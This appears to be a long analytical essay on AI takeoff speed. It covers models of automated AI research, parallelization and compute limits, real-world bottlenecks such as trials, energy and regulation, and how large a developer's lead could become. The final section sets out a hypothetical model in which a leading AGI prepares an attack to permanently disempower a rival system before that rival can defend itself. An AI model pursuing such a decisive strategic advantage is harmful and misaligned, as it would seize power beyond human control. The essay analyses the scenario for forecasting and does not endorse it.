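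None of these experiments tested superintelligences. The Navier–Stokes team solved a problem that human experts had failed to solve for decades, but superintelligence requires far broader ability than solving one mathematics problem demonstrates. The results also leave unclear whether more capable agents would gain more from working together. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only the larger models benefited from working together, which suggests that agents need some ability before they can use each other's help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, teams lost their advantage where one agent was already doing well. Superintelligences might therefore cooperate much better than today's agents but have less need to, at least on problems that one of them could solve alone.

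## Would more AI researchers make takeoff faster?

The experiments on teams of agents kept each agent's ability fixed, but a team doing AI research produces better AI. A modest improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The standard model

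In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how human research drives growth, and many forecasts of takeoff now use a version of it. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much research work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort, the number of researchers at work. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^a × A^(−b)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent a measures the returns to parallel effort. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

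If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast, since 10^0.6 is about 3.98. But once algorithms are eight times as good, keeping the original pace takes four times as many researchers.

Human research has followed this pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar trends in farming and drug development. Progress stayed steady because companies and governments kept adding researchers.

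Automation changes where the researchers come from. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that gets twice as much work out of each chip then supplies twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Growth accelerates if a is greater than b, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if b is greater. An explosion therefore requires the ratio a/b, which economists call the returns to research effort, to be above 1.

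In the example, a − b is 0.2, so each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2), or 87%, as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 7.7 years

and at that point the model diverges: A becomes infinite. Most of the growth comes near the end. Algorithms are about a thousand times better after 5.8 years and a million times better after 7.2. The first doubling sets the scale for everything after it, so if it took a month, the model would diverge in under eight months.

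The example's ratio of 1.5 is within the range of published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of these estimates, which generally compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

| Field of research | Central estimate of a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
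| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The figures for language models and computer vision come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives good reasons to distrust such estimates. Counting papers misses ideas that cross from one field to another, and counting a company's own staff leaves out the outside research the company uses. The progress figures are averages, which can hide sudden gains such as those from reasoning models. Nobody has data on what happens when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

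In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to fully automated AI research. If those estimates still held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

### Why growth can't reach infinity

An infinite A is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field believes A would actually become infinite. There may be an upper limit to how good algorithms can get, in which case progress would slow as they approached it.

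Ord also points to a limit that the equation leaves out. AI improves in rounds, because a person or an AI has to design a change, train or modify a model, test it and deploy it before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on wouldn't fit into any finite period, because their total grows without limit. If there is a shortest possible round, growth can still be much faster than exponential, but A can't become infinite by any date, however much each round improves the AI.

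Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the worked example, the eleventh doubling would take exactly three months. If each round doubled A and took at least three months, acceleration would stop after 5.8 years, with algorithms a thousand times better and still improving 16-fold a year. Some rounds are shorter, since developers can train a finished model further or change the software around it, but these also take time.

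So the limits that rule out infinity don't rule out an enormous change before growth levels off.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

The number of AI researchers would matter most when AI research is first fully automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so research effort could increase about a thousandfold.

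Under the standard equation, a jump like that would be dramatic even if the loop couldn't sustain itself. Suppose algorithms had been getting twice as good every year, and b is 0.8, so growth slows with every improvement. Progress would immediately be 63 times as fast, and the next ten doublings would take about four months. After about seven years, the pace would be back to one doubling a year, but by then algorithms would be a billion times better.

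*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt these numbers. In the standard model, research can go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. With a = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in little more than two hours. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, asks readers to imagine trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

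Trammell concludes that useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. At any moment, those means set a parallelization ceiling. Once research reaches it, extra researchers add nothing, whereas even with a low value of a, each one would still add something. The ceiling exists partly because some experiments have steps that must happen in sequence, as in Amdahl's formula, and partly because researchers are hard to coordinate. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited human research more than the ceiling has, so past data are little help in estimating how high the ceiling is.

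A simple example, which is not Trammell's, shows how much the ceiling could matter. It assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start and rises as A^h, where h measures how quickly better technology lets more researchers work at once. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(ah − b). In every case, a stays at 0.6, b stays at 0.4, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Value of h | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
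|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | Diverges after 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | 95% | Diverges after about 18.5 years |
| 2/3 | 100% | One doubling a year, indefinitely |
| 0.5 | 107% | Slows down; the tenth doubling takes 1.9 years |

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds, as it does when h is 1. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely, as when h is 2/3. The intermediate case is a slower explosion, which he says requires the technology to improve faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort.

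The row for 0.8 has the same outcome as this slower explosion but doesn't literally meet his condition. With chips fixed, the frontier and research effort both grow at the same rate as A, so neither outgrows the other. The row meets his condition only if "the frontier" means the effort needed to keep progress steady, which grows as A^(2/3).

The ceiling might also start well above the number of human researchers. Trammell expects automation could raise it sharply, because AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. Suppose the ceiling starts at ten times the initial research effort and then rises with an h of 2/3. Research would reach it after 5.8 years, when algorithms were a thousand times better. From then on, the ceiling would prevent a runaway, but algorithms would still improve exponentially, doubling about every three months, or thirteenfold a year.

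Nobody has measured h. Reorganising Cursor's agents helped a lot, but that doesn't show whether such gains can keep pace with a workforce that doubles every few months.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the standard model, growth in A means more AI labour of the same kind. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may understate what would happen, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

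*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that imply a rough exchange rate between the number of AI researchers and their ability. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Based on estimates from 2023, one more point is worth as much to research as running 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so one copy of it would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. That range is wide, and any such exchange rate assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

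Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects that assumption. If it were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Tadepalli builds a similar model of AI research itself. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

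Without greater capability, the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck. However many AI researchers there are,

most research possible = L × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what the human researchers could do by themselves, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, even unlimited AI labour raises total research only about sixfold if people still have to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they have to do a tenth.

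Greater capability without greater efficiency fails for a different reason. The same chips have to cover every newly automated task as well, so the AI workforce doesn't grow and each task gets a smaller share of it.

To see whether recent progress is fast enough, Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to exceed 1. The return on efficiency divides its yearly growth by the yearly growth of research staff, both in logarithms:

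0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling should automate about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45.

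Efficiency is therefore close to the threshold, while capability is well above it. But the inputs are uncertain, and when Tadepalli varied them in 200,000 simulations, an explosion occurred in 49%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion. The results also don't show that the number of researchers matters more than their quality, because doing the same task better counts as efficiency in this model.

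Adding researchers may not easily make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to pick problems worth solving, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the parts of this ability that concern experiments. A model or a human expert described experiments to a separate coding agent, which ran them one at a time on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The eight problems were in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of the chip's time. The best of at least two expert attempts set the standard for each problem.

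A model that reached the expert's result in half the computing time had a compute multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range: 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no structural component new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the test may not have given anyone much reason to invent something. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they retested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could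 be chance. The test also left out choosing which problems to work on, which may be the most important part of taste.

Better taste could help with Trammell's ceiling. The experiments ran one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing the sequence in half the time, and extra researchers could do little to achieve that.

### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If every idea needs its own experiment, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. Running the researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

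A shortage of computing for experiments matters more if experiments have to grow along with the models. Based on limited data, Chan and colleagues think software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a much larger model. But they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI might help them do it better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experimental computing was inconclusive.

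Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until somebody builds a larger computer. But they suggest that developers may have found this kind of algorithm because they were expanding their computing anyway. If chips became the main constraint, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without extra computing.

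The supply of chips need not stay fixed, either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add feedback between different kinds of research, and from research to the economy that pays for it. Loops that are too weak on their own can sustain each other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.6%. Each would slow down by itself. If a 1% improvement in either also raised the other's rate by 0.3%, their combined strength would be

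(0.8 + 0.6)/2 + √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 1.02

which is just above the threshold of 1. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the table of four effects.)

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if automation advances fast enough, which is a demanding condition. The hardware part of the loop is also slower than the software part because new chips have to be manufactured.

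### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that larger teams make AI much more intelligent. He also thinks the self-improvement loop is too weak to cause runaway progress, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology, and admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

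His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures suggest a smaller gap. In their model, the loop sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, the return to research is about 1. A unit of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.7 and adds roughly 6.5 points to the capabilities index. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

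To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They compare this with the 16-point improvement since early 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. On these figures, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two.

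Naam's larger factor could still be right. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up the staff's work speeds up only part of the research. In their model, a shortfall of five to ten times would follow if AI had made research overall only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in their own work.

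But these averages probably understate how strong the loop is now. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

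Jaffe and Sherburn's results point to an effect that the 9% figure may leave out. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI helps only by getting more research out of the computing that runs it. Better taste also gets more out of each experiment, and on *TasteVal* taste doubled with every 4.6 capability points, or about 15% per point. If the same trend held in a fully automated lab, the loop would sustain itself as long as one capability point was worth at least 23% more copies, which is within Cunningham and colleagues' range of 16% to 35%. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would need a value in the upper half of that range. It would fail altogether if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

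Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The share of simulations in which better taste alone produced a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend from small, easily scored problems holding for the largest research projects.

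Naam is probably right that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period these figures cover. His factor of five to ten is much less certain. It is also a poor guide to a lab where AI does all the research, because the gain from each capability point could be very different there.

### What to measure

Trammell proposes testing directly whether more researchers help, by giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. The problem could be making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The test would show how many agents can usefully work in parallel before extra ones mostly duplicate each other's work, and repeating it with better coordination tools would show how fast that ceiling can rise. The analysis would have to separate the limits of parallel work from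 the growing difficulty of the problem, since a larger population will also use up the easy improvements sooner.

The same test could also vary computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for staff. Companies could spend even less by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, a shortage of chips would probably hold back a large AI workforce.

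The most useful input to know in Tadepalli's model is how quickly leading AI models become more efficient. Estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

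The disagreement with Naam is mainly about how much research each capability point adds. Staff surveys are weak evidence because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. A company could get better evidence by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the previous one. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would sustain itself if a model one point better raised total research effort by more than 15%.

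Companies would also need to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than before but progress isn't, the returns to research are lower than the older estimates suggest.

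Much of this information exists only inside AI companies. They use new systems internally before anyone else does, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information in a standard form.

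## What limits change once thinking is cheap?

Suppose an AI company automates its research, and expert thinking soon costs almost nothing. An AI might then design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, and somebody would have to approve, manufacture and prescribe it.

Suppose a drug needs eight years of design and laboratory work, then two years of trials that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the design and laboratory work instantaneous, the drug is ready in two years instead of ten, which is five times faster. Adding more AIs can't reduce the time any further. This is an example of Amdahl's law, with the trials as the sequential part that limits the total speedup.

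The extra AIs could work on other drugs, though. With enough clinics and volunteers, a thousand drugs could go through trials at once, and medicine as a whole might advance much more than fivefold.

A better AI might also shorten the trials by designing more effective drugs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. If the trials in the example took nine months instead of two years, the whole project would be 13 times faster than it used to be.

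### The weakest link

Economists call a step like the trials a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain. Making a phone takes design, manufacturing, marketing and retail, and failure at any one can ruin the product. Tasks like these complement each other, so doing one much better adds little if the others stay the same. Jones carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s, but he is not nearly that much more productive.

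A simple version of the argument is

output compared with today = 1 / (s₁/q₁ + s₂/q₂ + …)

Here each s is a task's share of today's costs, and each q is how much of that task is done relative to today. Jones puts software at 2% of the US economy. With infinite software, its term vanishes and output rises to 1/0.98 times today's level, so Americans would be only about 2% richer.

Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links in a chain of tasks infinitely strong can have modest effects. But if the 20 tasks cost the same, the formula gives 1/(3/20), or about 6.7 times today's output, which would be an enormous change. The gain would be smaller if the tasks were stronger complements. If they were perfect complements, like left and right shoes, output wouldn't rise until the other three tasks improved too.

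Historical evidence suggests that giving machines new tasks has raised productivity more than improving them at old ones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the existing kinds of machine kept improving. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic. But it suggests that a million more copies of an AI may add less than one AI that can do something new.

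Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines take over the whole economy as fast as they have taken over the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

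Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in his fastest scenario. It argues that automation will come earlier than he assumes. The post has a point about timing, and the simulations' dates are less convincing than the weak-link argument itself. Both simulations take the pace of automation from a period when engineers had to design each machine for its task, whereas a general AI might learn hundreds of tasks at once.

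### What does extra intelligence buy?

Amodei thinks researchers should study the "marginal returns to intelligence." More intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit those returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

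Amodei applies this to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI instances that are each smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. A million of them at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking every year. Yet he expects them to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, only five to 20 times the usual pace. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

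His case for even this much speed favours both better minds and more of them. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large population could pursue hundreds at the same time.

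Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. This example relies on hindsight, because biologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and even a brilliant AI might have needed years of experiments to find out which one was useful.

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, puts numbers on the idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He starts from a research budget that spends a third on machines and other equipment and two-thirds on people. With the strength of complementarity he uses in his main examples,

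largest possible speedup = 1 / (share of spending on tasks AI doesn't do)²

The speedup is squared because the laboratory can reallocate its budget. If all the equipment became infinitely productive, the simple weak-link formula would give a speedup of 1.5. But the laboratory could also move the third of its budget that it had been spending on equipment to the remaining tasks, which would give another factor of 1.5, for a total speedup of 2.25.

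| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Largest speedup |
|---|---|
| Half of what equipment does now | 1.44 |
| Everything equipment does now | 2.25 |
| That, and a quarter of what people do | 4 |
| That, and nine-tenths of what people do | 225 |

To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least about half of human researchers' tasks, however brilliant or numerous the AIs were. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how productive AI has to be. If it did 60% of the human tasks, it would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, but at 80% it would only have to be about ten times as productive.

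These figures depend heavily on how strongly research tasks complement each other. The paper takes its estimate from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which looked at differences between people in a team, and machines may combine differently. The formula also assumes that money can buy more of whatever is scarce, but paying for more trials doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether a drug is still safe after two years.

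### Six limits outside the computer

More AIs can run more experiments at once if there are enough laboratories, but they can't make cells grow faster. A better AI might need fewer experiments or find quicker ones. Amodei suggests that AI could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals. He also describes cases where neither more AIs nor better ones would help much. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, so even a superintelligence might have to wait for a larger accelerator, though it could help build one sooner.

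Chaotic systems such as the weather are even harder to predict. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

*Manufacturing.* Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine. More AIs could run more factories, and a more capable AI might design a vaccine that is easier to make.

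Factories also depend on unwritten know-how. On his blog, Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors are so smooth that the largest bump on one the size of Germany would be a millimetre high. Each employee knows different tricks, and nobody knows them all. Like Sotala, Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks from sensors. It could then test small changes and keep the ones that work. This would take a lot of data and attention but no exceptional intelligence, so it suits a large number of ordinary AIs. They would still have to wait for the machines to finish each test.

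*Energy.* Having more AIs makes this limit worse, since each one uses power. If a humanoid robot drew an average of 500 watts, a billion of them would need 500 gigawatts, more than a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. A better AI could design more efficient chips and motors, or help build power stations more cheaply. But efficiency can't improve forever, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

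An AI can already operate laboratory equipment and other machines through a computer, but a million AIs with a thousand robots can do only a thousand robots' worth of physical work. Better AI could make a cheap robot skilful enough to be useful, though progress in robotics has been slower than in software. Jones notes that self-driving cars have needed more than 20 years of development since they raced across a desert in 2005.

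The need for permission can limit change. Neither more AIs nor better ones can make a government approve a drug. A better AI can provide clearer evidence, but people decide how much evidence is enough, and they can change the rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people often stop at the observation that clinical trials are slow. They want to go on to ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself.

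Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of a view that often ignores such obstacles. This is a little unfair, because his essay includes human constraints among its five limits and discusses clinical trials at length. They actually disagree with him about how quickly institutions will change. The COVID-19 vaccines show that regulators can move fast in an emergency, but Kapoor and colleagues point to the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

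The need for permission also restrains only AIs and owners that obey the law. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

*Adoption.* Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even after AI can do every task that somebody can describe. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to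 the many things radiologists do besides reading scans.

More AIs could help more organisations adapt at the same time, and a better AI might need less help from its users. New companies can also avoid much of the difficulty of adapting by organising themselves around AI from the start. They would put pressure on software firms and banks sooner than on schools, courts or hospitals, which new competitors can't easily replace.

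### Large effects without an explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith wrote that almost every AI safety discussion he hears centres on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that he increasingly doubts this is the right discussion. In his Noahpinion post about the value of more intelligence, he explains why AI's effects on the economy could be very large even without an explosion.

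Smith is puzzled that machines are, by his standards, already smarter than people, yet most people's lives have hardly changed and productivity growth has been good rather than amazing. Bottlenecks could explain this, and so could diminishing returns to intelligence, if people already do many tasks nearly as well as possible. Smith doesn't know whether they do, but he thinks AI could transform the economy either way, because businesses can build more of it. A country can't quickly raise its supply of educated people, but it can build data centres and robots by reinvesting part of what it produces. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. His argument depends on how much AI can be built, so it doesn't require AIs to be smarter than people.

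Another of his arguments favours bigger systems instead. Smith suspects that parts of nature and society follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for any person to grasp or explain but regular enough for AI to use. Human language seems to follow one, since language models handle it well although linguists never found simple rules that do. If plasma, say, also follows a cloud law, one system may have to take in a vast amount of data together to find it. A thousand agents that exchange short summaries could miss it, just as human research teams would. This is speculative, and language is the only good example so far.

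Genewein and colleagues describe a cognitive industrialization in which any tasks that still needed people would become the economy's bottlenecks, giving businesses more reason to automate them. They think a series of transformations may be more likely than a single one when AGI arrives. They also say that even a superintelligence might not be able to do some things, such as cure ageing or restore the climate.

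### Robots that build robots

If businesses keep automating whichever task is scarcest, they might remove the physical limits one after another. Today a new factory needs workers, and a country has only so many. If AI ran the machines and robots did the manual work, each new factory could produce the workforce for the next. The robots could also build power stations, laboratories and chip plants. The stock of robots would then grow each year by

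r × v/c − d

where v is the value a robot produces in a year, c is what it costs to build, r is the share of that value its owners reinvest in more robots, and d is the share of robots that wear out.

Suppose a robot costs $100,000, including its share of the factory, the mine and the power supply. It produces $60,000 a year, and the owners reinvest half of that. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year, the stock grows by 20% a year and takes about 38 years to go from a million robots to a billion. If better AI halved the cost of a robot, growth would rise to 50% a year and the same expansion would take 17 years. The owners could also reach 50% at the original cost by reinvesting everything.

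The number of AIs doesn't appear in the formula. Extra minds speed up this loop only if they find cheaper designs, keep the machines busier or run factories that would otherwise stand idle. After that, the pace depends on how long things take to build. Even a slow loop might eventually produce a billion robots, which could run a billion jobs at once, and numbers might then matter a great deal.

The loop needs machines for every step, from digging up ore to repairing a broken robot arm, and no industry comes close to that today. It would also need land, minerals and permission to use them, none of which robots can make. If people still had to do tasks that make up 5% of today's costs, output could rise to at most 20 times its present level under the simple weak-link formula. If everyone replaced by a machine could move into those tasks, the limit might be as high as 400 times.

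Even if people still do a few steps in the loop, it could therefore change the world more than the Industrial Revolution has so far. Charles Jones largely agrees about the eventual outcome, since he accepts that growth could explode, "but slowly". The argument that change will be fast depends on AI learning physical work about as quickly as it learned to write code, and on governments letting companies build mines, factories and power stations much faster than they do now.

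## Does a fast takeoff leave one system in the lead, or several?

The speed of takeoff also affects how many developers are still competing when it ends. A three-month lead over the nearest rival is a small advantage if AI improves slightly in that time, and a huge one if it improves dramatically.

### What three months are worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and let A again be the quality of their algorithms. If A grows steadily at tenfold a year, the leader's A is always 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, times the follower's.

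If growth accelerates, the ratio widens. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, where each doubling took 87% as long as the one before, A is proportional to (time left)^(−5), counting down to the moment when the model diverges. When the leader has T years left, the follower has T + 0.25, so

leader's A ÷ follower's A = ((T + 0.25) / T)^5

| Time the leader has left | How far ahead the leader is |
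|---|---|
| 7.7 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.1 times |
| 6 months | 7.6 times |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 525 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row, but the leader gets more and more done in three months. Growth that slows down has the opposite effect. If A were proportional to the fifth power of the time since the start, a three-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.29 after five years and only 1.06 after twenty.

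The calculation assumes no copying, theft, trade or physical limit. Assuming no physical limit matters most for the bottom row, because with five weeks left the leader's algorithms would be doubling in quality in less than five days. If each doubling took at least three months, as in the earlier example with long training runs, the leader would never be more than twice as good as the follower. If there is a limit to how good algorithms can get, the follower would catch up three months after the leader reached it.

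A short lead would be valuable even in a less extreme case. Chan and colleagues think AI progress could become ten times as fast as it is today. Three months would then bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a follower three months behind would trail by 35 points, roughly the difference between the late-2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1.

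### From a lead to a victory

A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can act on it before the follower can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between an attack and a defence. The first AGI to finish its takeoff starts preparing an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The second finishes its own takeoff later, by the length of the lag, and starts preparing a defence. Only one survives if

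attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes three days. The follower is safe on day 18, 12 days before the attack is ready. Even if the numbers are uncertain by a few days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes six days to prepare, a single winner is almost certain.

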